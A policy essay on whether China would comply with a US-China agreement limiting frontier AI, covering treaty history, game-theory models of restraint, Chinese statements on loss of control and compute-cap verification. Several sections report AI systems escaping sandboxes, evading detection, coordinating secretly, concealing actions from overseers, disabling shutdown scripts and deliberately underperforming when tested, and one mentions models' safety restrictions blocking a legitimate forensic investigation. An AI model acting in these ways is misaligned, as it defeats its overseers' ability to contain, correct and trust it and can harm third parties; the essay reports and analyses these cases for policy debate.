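| No help with nuclear weapons or missiles | Vague about dual-use goods | Foreign intelligence agencies | American sanctions on sellers | Mixed | State transfers stopped, company sales continue |

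Precise terms do not seem to produce compliance, but they do make a breach obvious. Nobody disputes that China missed its Phase One purchase target, which was set in dollars, but people still argue about why Chinese hackers targeted navigation software.

Independent monitoring helped end the ozone case and narrowed the chemical one. Everyone could also see the purchases falling short, but that did not help. The threat of punishment may explain the difference, because hacking fell most sharply around the time Washington was threatening sanctions, while missing the purchase target had few consequences for China.

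Beijing's own interest fits the results better than any other single factor. China kept its promises best when it had little to give up, as with an old chemical programme and a gas that had substitutes. This weakens the case for an AI agreement, because a cap on frontier AI would require China to give up a great deal. It also fits McGuire's view that Beijing would keep an AI agreement only if it feared being caught and punished. But it is easy to attribute a result to interest once the result is known, and someone who had to judge China's interest in advance might have judged it differently.

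These cases can't support a general rate of Chinese compliance. If the chemical and ozone promises count as kept in the end, the hacking and purchase promises count as broken, and the others are left out as mixed or unresolved, China kept two of four. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the chance that China keeps a promise would then run from about 7 to 93 percent. That calculation treats the cases as tosses of the same weighted coin, but they involve different ministries and decades, and analysts remember them largely because something went wrong.

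Any count of the promises China has kept and broken also omits those that were easiest to break in secret. Nobody knows whether China tested a nuclear bomb in 2020 or kept a biological weapons programme, because nobody could inspect. Compliance with the Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions can't be checked either. Hawks can therefore fairly object that China's true record may be worse than the visible one.

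The cases are more useful as a guide to the terms of an agreement. A cap on compute most resembles the test ban, because it would forbid something that Beijing has strong reasons to want and that outsiders can't easily see. Given China's record on the test ban, a cap without inspections would be a bad bet for Washington. It is much harder to predict how China would behave under a cap with intrusive inspections and a serious penalty, because it has never accepted such inspections of a technology it was racing to develop.

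## Would a limit bind a democracy more tightly than an autocracy?

Some hawks have an objection that doesn't depend on China's record of keeping promises. It is the claim of asymmetric compliance, which Dodge and Hochberg assert in a few sentences, without a source. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Both countries sign a cap on training compute. In the United States the cap becomes law, and it applies to companies such as OpenAI and Google.
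2. American courts, auditors, journalists and whistleblowers make it hard for those companies, or for the government, to break the law in secret.
3. In China the Communist Party stands above courts and regulators. If its leaders want a company to exceed the cap, nobody inside the country can stop them or publicise it.
4. American companies therefore stop at the cap while Chinese companies carry on.
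5. American politicians who backed the treaty don't want to admit that it has failed, so Washington responds late or not at all.

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, thinks some cooperation on AI risk is necessary. But in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), she writes that American courts, companies, journalists and local communities all push AI policy in different directions, while Chinese experts can advise only within limits set by the state. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned about big data surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. An engineer who reported a secret training run at a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to expect better treatment.

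### Three treaties that failed

Hawks support the argument with three treaties from the last century, and each failed in a different way.

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Dodge and Hochberg say the other parties knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to punish them. The main problem was this unwillingness to respond, although Germany at first cheated in secret, training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s.

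Versailles is an awkward example for this argument, because Germany was a democracy when the secret cheating took place. It had a free press, and in 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article about covert work on an air force. But most Germans resented the treaty. The violators went unpunished, while a German court later sent the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison for revealing secrets. When Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription in 1935, Britain responded within months by signing a naval agreement that let Germany exceed the Versailles limits.

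The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The R Street Institute uses it as an example of open withdrawal. Japan left and built without restriction after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. But Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, two years before the treaty ended, so the other navies had time to prepare.

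Congress also held American shipbuilders back, since until the mid-1930s it did not pay for as many warships as the naval treaties allowed. The United States did restrain itself more than its rival, but largely because voters disliked spending money on ships. A hawk could fairly reply that the treaty made low spending easier to defend. By contrast, American companies are spending so heavily on AI that they are unlikely to stop well short of a cap.

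The hawks' best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built what the R Street Institute calls one of the largest programmes in history. The institute adds that South Africa and Iraq also cheated.

Even so, Richard Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in 1969, so the convention did not make the United States give one up. The institute also overstates its case in saying that complying countries never saw the cheating coming. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Washington publicly questioned Soviet compliance the following year. With no inspectors to settle the matter, Moscow blamed tainted meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

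Dodge and Hochberg also say that Soviet-era treaties kept Americans from learning about the weapons covered, while a cheating adversary went on learning. A country that really stopped frontier AI training would likewise stop discovering what larger models can do, and its analysts might not recognise the signs of a rival's secret model. This is a strong objection to a halt but a weaker one to a cap, because companies could still study models up to the permitted size.

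### How firmly would American law hold?

An AI treaty would not necessarily bind American companies. Many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An informal understanding between two presidents has even less legal force. A cap on compute would need a statute with penalties, and the companies would lobby over its terms.

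When Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The delay was public knowledge because Congress debated the costs openly.

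Washington has so far preferred voluntary rules on AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which the government can test powerful models thirty days before their release. He had cancelled a ninety-day version two weeks earlier, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. When Chinese experts say that America barely regulates AI, Americans point to California's SB 53 and existing consumer-protection rules, as Geopolitechs reported, but those rules don't cap the size of a training run.

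Export controls are a better test, because they are binding American limits on AI hardware. In 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. If the prosecutors are right, the authorities caught an insider at an American company, but only after the servers had shipped. Prosecutors would probably watch companies just as closely under a cap, and some people would probably still try to evade it.

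A democracy can also leave an agreement legally. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Only his 2019 withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a response to an alleged violation, Russia's deployment of a banned missile.

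These withdrawals were open, so they gave Washington none of the secret advantage that hawks fear China would gain. But they still hurt a partner that had made concessions it could not take back. If China let inspectors into its data centres and the next American president withdrew from the agreement, the Americans would keep what they had learned.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts doubt that an American commitment would survive Congress or a change of government, and some fear that Washington would later use China's concessions as evidence that China was "non-compliant". A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, warned that the language of arms control could disguise one-sided limits on China. State media have an obvious interest in making this argument, but the American exits from earlier agreements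 would make any country cautious.

Some Chinese observers also told Geopolitechs that Washington negotiates when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is overwhelming. McGuire recommends widening the American lead before negotiating. If these observers are typical, Beijing would be especially suspicious of an offer made then.

### Whom do Chinese companies obey?

Chinese AI companies live under stricter rules than American ones. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their models with the government and test them before release. Sheehan says the tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power", and a model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial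 uses.

The state also has harsher tools. Wang reports that the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely vanished from public life for five years after he criticised financial regulators. If China's leaders wanted their companies to stay under a cap, they could probably enforce it faster than Congress could pass one.

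So Chinese companies would ignore a limit only if the Party wanted them to. This is some comfort to advocates of an agreement, but it doesn't answer the hawks' main worry. The registration system shows that Beijing enforces rules that serve its own purposes, in this case mostly censorship. It would not necessarily catch a model that a laboratory trained for the army and never released to the public.

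Some cheating could also happen without orders from Beijing. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay written for a policy exercise run by Apart Research, examines how a proposed twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models might fail inside China. Local officials gain from growth and prestige, so they might help a favoured AI company delay inspections or tone down its safety reports. The essay cites China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This declined only after Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. Scientists linked the illegal CFC-11 to the same two provinces.

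The essay also describes Chinese enforcement of existing AI rules as "selective and uneven". But it points out that international inspectors work in China's civil nuclear industry alongside regulators who answer to Party-led ministries. Outsiders could check China's data centres without an independent Chinese AI regulator, as long as Beijing let them in.

### Do democracies cover up a partner's cheating?

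Durns wrote in the Washington Examiner that American policymakers in the Cold War became too invested in the arms control process, and that elected officials who had backed a treaty were "often reluctant to reveal" its failures. He gives no example, but the INF Treaty is one. By American accounts, Russia began flight-testing the banned missile in the late 2000s, and Washington did not publicly accuse it of a violation until 2014.

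Ronald Reagan was much quicker to allege a violation. American satellites spotted a suspicious Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and by January 1984 he had formally accused Moscow of breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Reagan had not negotiated the treaty and was sceptical of arms control, so he had little to lose by making the accusation. Similarly, the administration that accused China in 2026 of a secret nuclear test had already said it would resume American testing.

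How quickly a democracy calls out cheating therefore depends on who is in office. A president who had signed an AI agreement with Xi would have reason to play down doubtful evidence, but the opposition in Congress would have reason to publicise it. A deal would be most vulnerable to the problem Durns describes if only the White House saw the evidence.

### What political scientists have found

In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) reviews several reasons scholars have to expect democracies to keep treaties better. Leaders used to constitutional limits at home may accept legal limits abroad, governments can write treaty rules into domestic law, and campaign groups can use a treaty to embarrass their own government. But Simmons warns that the evidence is hard to interpret, because governments tend to sign agreements that suit them anyway, so high compliance may only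 show that the promises were easy to keep.

Countries that accept the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for things like foreign trade, and the Fund records which of them do so anyway. Research on 133 countries found that, among those that had made the promise, democracy made little or no difference to whether they kept it, but the rule of law made a large difference. Moving from a fairly low to a fairly high score on a six-point rule-of-law scale cut the probability of a violation by 45 percentage points.

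That result favours the hawks, since their argument is about law more than elections. But when von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same rule and accounted for unmeasured reasons why some countries promise and others don't, she found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons later called the methods for correcting this selection bias "highly imperfect", so the question is still open. Currency rules also differ from limits on AI because investors can punish a government that breaks a currency rule.

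Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, separated autocracies into types and found that most differed little from democracies in signing and keeping treaties. The exception was "bossism", in which one man dominates a ruling party. These regimes signed treaties more readily than democracies did and complied with them less.

China is harder to classify than it used to be. For a generation after Mao, its leaders shared power and retired more or less on schedule, but Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. If China now counts as a boss regime, Chyzh's result weakens the case for an agreement. It also weakens the idea that a treaty would bind the United States, because governments of every type complied less when the other party was a boss.

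Research on military alliances is mixed too:

- Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, argue that democratic leaders pay a high price for breaking promises, foresee it, and design their alliances accordingly.
- Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found democracies less likely than other states to drop an alliance when a leader with different supporters took power. This counts against the Chinese analysts' fear of American elections, although Bush and Trump both abandoned agreements that earlier presidents had made.
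- Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue that a long-lasting alliance is not necessarily a reliable one.
- Nieman and Gibler found that reliability depended on a country's strategic situation and its chances to back out, and not on its domestic institutions.

None of this research measures how often governments cheat in secret, because an ally that fails to join a war can't hide it. There is also less direct evidence on regime type than the confidence of the debate suggests. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, say nobody had systematically studied how regime type affects compliance. They designed an experiment in which 2,000 senior officials in ten countries would judge hypothetical treaties. They expected officials in autocracies to think more like those in democracies when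 a treaty was technical, respected state autonomy and had the support of other autocracies. A compute cap with inspectors is technical, but it would intrude deeply on state autonomy.

Kaplow (2013) argues that a state's decision to comply with an arms control or trade agreement depends on whether it expects others to comply. If Washington believed, even wrongly, that Beijing was cheating on a two-country agreement, it could cheat or withdraw too. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, Tobias Risse found that democracies favour nuclear arms control more than other states do only when fellow democracies propose it. A cap drafted in Beijing would therefore struggle to win support in Washington, just as Cai Cuihong expects China to reject rules drafted in Washington.

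### Who would find out?

The hawks' argument is strongest on openness. The American government can break its own rules, but it has trouble keeping the violations secret. After Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's biological weapons, CIA officers kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975, roughly five years later. China's legislature does not publicly investigate the Party's secret services.

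A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a secret training project has 1,000 people who know about it. In the United States, say, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. In China, where the penalties are worse and newspapers can't print the story, say the chance is 1 in 20,000. (These figures are invented.) The probability that somebody exposes the project within a year is

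United States: 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

China: 1 − 0.99995^1000 ≈ 5 percent.

Suppose a government gains G by cheating undetected and suffers a penalty C if exposed. If the probability of exposure is p, the government benefits on average from cheating unless C is greater than G × (1 − p) ÷ p. On these figures, a penalty of about 0.6 times the gain would deter Washington, but deterring Beijing would take nearly 20 times the gain. No plausible sanction is that large if cheating could bring a decisive lead in AI.

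If inspectors had an independent 50 percent chance of finding a secret project in either country, the chance of exposure would rise to about 82 percent in the United States and 52 percent in China, and the penalty needed to deter Beijing would fall to about 0.9 times the gain. Whether inspectors could do that well depends on how easily a country can hide chips and data centres.

The asymmetry is therefore worst for an agreement that relies on each government to police itself. Inspections would raise the chance of exposing a Chinese violation much more than the chance of exposing an American one, so Washington has a strong reason to insist on them and Beijing has a reason to resist them, even if it does not plan to cheat.

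## Do both governments stand to lose if AI escapes human control?

A government that can cheat in secret may still keep a promise if breaking it would put that government in danger, and safety advocates rely on this reasoning. An AI system that nobody could stop would threaten both the country that built it and its rival, probably the builder first, because it would start out on the builder's computers. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power in China, so it has obvious reasons to fear such a system.

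Mark Beall told Congress in 2025 that the United States was in two races with China. After meeting Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing, he argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that an AI threat from a Chinese company raises the risk for Beijing just as one from an American company does for Washington. He also wants tighter export controls and unrestrained competition in chips and models, so a hawk can accept his argument without giving up much else.

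Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, agree that both countries want humanity to survive. But they say that American and Chinese interests diverge over outcomes between the best and the worst, where each government cares about which gains more power. A government might run a small risk of disaster for a large enough advantage over its rival.

### When is restraint worth it?

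A simple game shows how large the risk has to be. Washington and Beijing each choose either to restrain their frontier AI or to race. If both restrain, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains A and the other loses A, but there is also a chance q of a catastrophe that lowers each country's score by C. If both race, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of catastrophe rises to r. Washington's average scores are below, and Beijing's mirror them.

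| | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restrains | 0 | −A − qC |
| Washington races | A − qC | −rC |

If Beijing holds back, Washington does better by holding back too only when the expected loss from a catastrophe (qC) is greater than the advantage of racing alone (A). If A is 10 and C is 100, the chance of catastrophe (q) has to be above 10 percent. Below that, a government that cared only about its own survival and power would race even if its rival kept its word.

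The answer to a racing rival can be different. Suppose the second racer raises the chance of catastrophe by a quarter, so that r is 1.25 times q. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | Best answer if the rival restrains | Best answer if the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed before restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race (5 against 0) | Race (−6.25 against −15) | Even certainty is not enough |
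| 12% | Restrain (0 against −2) | Race (−15 against −22) | 78% |
| 20% | Restrain (0 against −10) | Race (−25 against −30) | 33% |

At 20 percent, each government would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. But if its rival is racing anyway, most of the danger already exists, and a government that holds back faces that danger and also falls behind.

The last column shows how sure each government must be that the other will hold back. If Washington thinks Beijing will hold back with probability s, its average score is −30(1 − s) if it holds back too and −10s − 25(1 − s) if it races. The two are equal when s is one third. If the estimated risk from AI is 12 percent, they are equal when s is 78 percent. So the more dangerous both governments think AI is, the less verification they need.

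At a 5 percent risk, both governments would still be better off if both held back than if both raced, but each would gain 5 by cheating. An agreement could survive only if punishment cancelled that gain. The danger still helps a little, because without it each would gain 10 by cheating.

The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If each country's programme had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance with both racing would be 36 percent. If Beijing raced, Washington would then score −36 by racing too and −30 by holding back, so it would do better to stop even without a treaty. The shared-interest argument therefore supports a treaty only when the danger is great enough to make mutual restraint attractive but not great enough to make each side stop by itself.

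MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think neither side needed the other's promise in the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions. Biden and Xi each had their own reasons for wanting humans to keep that decision, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend more parallel restraint of this kind, without bargaining over limits. That would work for precautions each country would take anyway, but neither is likely to cap its own frontier AI on those terms.

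Each government weighs its own estimate of the danger against what it hopes to gain. If Washington put the danger at 20 percent and Beijing put it at 5 percent, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington would race too once it realised this. If Beijing valued an AI advantage at 30 instead of 10, because it feared permanent domination by the United States, its threshold for holding back would be 30 percent. Much of the dispute between hawks and advocates is about how great Chinese leaders think the danger is and how much they value an AI advantage.

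### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese regulators have been writing about loss of control since at least 2024. That September, a framework produced under the guidance of the internet regulator said nobody could rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. A later commentary on the regulator's website said the framework's principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

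TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, published the newest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026. The committee writes that AI has begun to improve itself in a self-reinforcing way, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

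These documents are good evidence of what Chinese specialists think. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) described the previous edition as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understood the risks. Leaders may take a different view from their advisers, though Xi said publicly in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and repeated the point to Trump in September and November.

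Chinese officials also have reasons to sound worried. The committee published its framework in English as well as Chinese, and a columnist in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) thought it was clearly aimed at Western readers. The framework appeared on September 14, two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the next day, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun cited the framework as proof that Beijing takes AI risks seriously and urged the world to keep AI from "getting out of control".

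A warning from China's Ministry of State Security is somewhat better evidence, because the ministry published it on WeChat, whose readers are mostly Chinese. *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, a Global Times article, describes the case behind the warning, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In May and June, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there, sharing test answers and ways to avoid detection. When the site's administrators began deleting pages, some agents warned the others and some made backups. The ministry said that agents teaching each other to evade safeguards had already breached the boundaries of AI safety. The case also embarrassed an American company, so the warning was useful as propaganda whether or not the ministry was frightened.

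Rules that cost Chinese companies money would be better evidence that Beijing takes the risk seriously than warnings are. Guidelines issued in May require developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and CNA reports that officials have begun drafting a compulsory national standard. Neither limits how powerful a model may be. As an example of Beijing putting caution before speed, CNA cites the wait that chatbot companies faced in 2023, but the rules behind it were mostly about censorship. The wait shows that Beijing can slow its companies down, but not that it would do so out of concern about losing control of AI.

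No official statement gives a probability that AI will escape human control. Chinese officials say that loss of control needs "attention" or that they can't rule it out, which could mean a 1 percent chance or a 30 percent chance. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to PTI.

### Scientists and laboratories

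Chinese AI policy experts often describe loss of control as a real danger. After the May summit, Concordia AI, an AI safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, collected their views in its newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two governments should assess together. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected think tank, argued that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead a global response. Concordia AI chose these examples rather than polling experts, so they don't show how common such views are.

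Chinese and Western scientists have also made joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both Turing Award winners, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These scientists have prestige in China, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua says such meetings already cover many of the technical questions that governments would need to settle. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argues that the obstacles are mostly political.

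Chinese laboratories have begun to test for the same dangers. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published tests of Chinese and American models for abilities such as copying themselves and deceiving their operators. No model crossed the laboratory's red line, the level at which it would consider the risk unacceptable, but some reasoning models came close enough to count as a warning. Singer concludes that recognition of the most extreme risks "is no longer one-sided", which seems right for researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has put his name to a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times.

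Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. In the game, how high a government ranks a risk matters more than whether it agrees the risk exists. A leader can sincerely believe that AI could escape human control and still think that the economy, or catching up with the United States, matters more.

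### Growth and catching up

The same framework that warns of self-improving AI makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI safety governance. TC260 also calls preventing risks the starting point and the goal of the work. But it counts foreign export controls among the security risks to AI, on the grounds that they cut off supplies of chips and software. In talks on AI risks, Chinese negotiators could therefore raise American export controls as one of those risks.

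Chinese officials have been pushing since early 2026 to bring AI into every industry, according to CNA. They generally treat it as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state supervision can manage. In the game's terms, they may accept that an uncontrolled AI would be terrible (a high C) but trust their own safeguards to make it unlikely (a low q). Accidents at American companies may not weaken that belief, since officials can blame them on American carelessness.

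Beall heard the same order of priorities in Beijing. He writes that his Chinese counterparts complained about export controls, limits on renting American computing power, and blacklists of Chinese companies, and only then asked to discuss managing risks. McGuire also thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, offered another explanation. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times. Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has a commercial interest in faster development. But if he is right, China's estimate of the danger will rise as its models improve, and a larger American lead might mean Chinese engineers take longer to see their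 own systems misbehave.

This may already have happened. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, CNA reported. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of AI agents escaping their developers' control happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI researchers had about 1,200 agents working on ExploitGym, a large set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit real software flaws, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible, and the agents, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, looked for other ways to succeed. They escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), left notes for one another, reached the open internet and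 eventually broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

ChinaTalk's account draws on OpenAI's report and an investigation by the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research. No agent told a human what was happening. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their records to hide what they had done.

The agents did not appear to be trying to harm anyone, and the damage was limited. But OpenAI had built a test environment specifically to contain them and did not notice their escape. A Chinese laboratory with less computing power but similar methods could make the same mistake, and its agents could as easily end up in a Chinese hospital's network as in an American one. The incident is therefore good evidence for the advocates' claim that loss of control endangers the builder. It is much weaker evidence about q, because a break-in at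 one company is far less serious than a catastrophe.

When Hugging Face tried to examine the attack with leading American models, the models' safety restrictions got in the way, so it used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone may download and run. Chinese headlines celebrated the model as having saved an American company. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CNBC that it helped to contain the attack very quickly. But ChinaTalk concluded that Hugging Face used it mostly to investigate afterwards, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who studied both reports, found no evidence that open models had provided much defence in real time.

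Some Chinese reactions were more serious. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to CNA. Two weeks later TC260 included the same danger in its framework. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran a long, sober report on the attack but proposed no new policy. ChinaTalk judged that Beijing understood such threats would reach China but did not yet feel any urgency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects China to act only when AI safety becomes a domestic priority, and compares this with its climate policy a decade ago.

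Washington responded in a similarly limited way. Trump and Xi had agreed to an AI dialogue in May, before the attack, but the attack may well explain why the two governments agreed in September to a channel for reporting incidents. Trump still ruled out any brakes on American AI, and the channel may not do much. The Korea Times recalled that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon.

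In the following months, both governments became more willing to talk about rogue agents, but neither agreed to limit frontier AI. Their estimates of the danger may have risen, but not enough to change what either was willing to give up.

### Would it take a missile crisis?

McGuire's point that Chinese leaders never lived through a Cuban Missile Crisis might explain why the events of July changed so little. But he lists waiting for an AI crisis as only one of three ways to change Beijing's attitude. The others are to let China catch up and hope for good faith, and to put it under maximum pressure. He rejects waiting because it would gamble on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus."

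The Hugging Face incident was very different from the missile crisis. Nobody died, and no leader had to make a decision within hours. The attacker and the victim were both companies based in the United States, so for Chinese leaders it was another country's accident. An AI system that escaped from a Chinese company and shut down part of China's power grid would be a closer equivalent.

McGuire's claim that the two superpowers agreed on nothing substantive before the crisis is too strong, though. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to ban nuclear explosions in Antarctica, in a 1959 treaty with ten other countries, and both had voluntarily stopped nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. These were small steps, and the voluntary pause collapsed, but both governments did sometimes restrain themselves before the crisis.

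A scare can also push a weaker country to race harder. The Soviet Union backed down over Cuba when it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. It then accepted a hotline and a partial test ban, but it also built up its arsenal so quickly that by about 1970 it had at least as many intercontinental missiles as the Americans. When Beall brought up the nuclear cooperation that followed the crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beijing could conclude that it should catch up before negotiating.

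The same problem affects the maximum pressure that McGuire prefers, because it is meant to make Chinese leaders afraid of American AI rather than of losing control of their own. In the game, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent but fear of American AI raises the harm of being left behind from 10 to 30. Beijing would then need to be 71 percent sure that Washington was holding back, up from 33 percent, before restraint made sense. Pressure could make China both more eager to negotiate and less willing to stop while it waited for a deal.

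McGuire could reply that a China without American chips would not be able to race effectively, however frightened it was. Brundage and Werner are less sure. They think that if Beijing came to see AI as a threat to the party's survival, it could build an enormous data centre, using five or ten gigawatts of power, much faster than the United States could. They recommend assuring Beijing that Washington doesn't intend to use AI to destabilise its rule. That might make falling behind seem less dangerous to Beijing, but Washington would find it hard to make the assurance credible while tightening chip controls.

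### Terrorists are an easier case

Even McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to build a biological weapon, and that this will eventually require cooperation. Bessent gave the same purpose for the talks when he announced them in May. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests a voluntary list of AI-enabled cyberattacks that neither country would accept.

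In the game, agreement comes more easily here because neither government gains anything when a model helps a terrorist. To prevent this, each gives up only the money spent on safeguards and some convenience for users. If a government gives up 1 instead of 10, with C still at 100, precautions are worth taking once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent, even if that government doesn't believe that AI might take over the world.

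Because China prefers open models, it would give up more by restricting dangerous AI than it first appears. Almost all leading Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and Chinese companies use open release to spread their technology around the world. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and TC260 acknowledges that developers can't repair every copy. A rule against releasing the most dangerous models openly would help keep them from terrorists, but MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure for one as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Washington would also find the rule awkward to propose, because the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

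An agreement about terrorists could also fail to address the main danger, which is losing control of AI. A company can lose control of its best model even if no outsider can use it, as OpenAI did with agents it was only testing. Preventing that may require limits on what the two countries build, and hawks most doubt Beijing's willingness to accept them.

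## How could compliance with a limit on AI be checked?

Inspectors would make cheating much riskier for a government if they had something to inspect, but Dodge and Hochberg argue that they would not. In a passage that Claude largely wrote, they say that countries compete over GPU-hours, model weights, engineering talent and electricity, and that none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.) In the part they wrote themselves, they say that proprietary models "make effective verification impossible".

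China hawks are right that limits on model weights and talent would be hard to check, since a finished model fits on a portable drive and nobody can count ideas. A cap on training compute would be easier to check because it limits GPU-hours, which require chips that somebody has to buy, house, cool and power. A run that uses 100,000 chips draws about 100 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 80,000 American homes.

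Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denying chips to China only works if officials can find out where the chips go. They admit that the current controls leak, and cite three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing Nvidia chips. If officials can't track chips at all, export controls and a cap both fail. But if they can track chips moderately well, an agreement would help them, because treaty inspectors could enter Chinese buildings that export officials rarely visit.

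### The original design

Most later proposals build on one by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model). It works like this:

1. Governments trace every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards, so that they know who owns it.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in, low-level software) briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. It also records a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.
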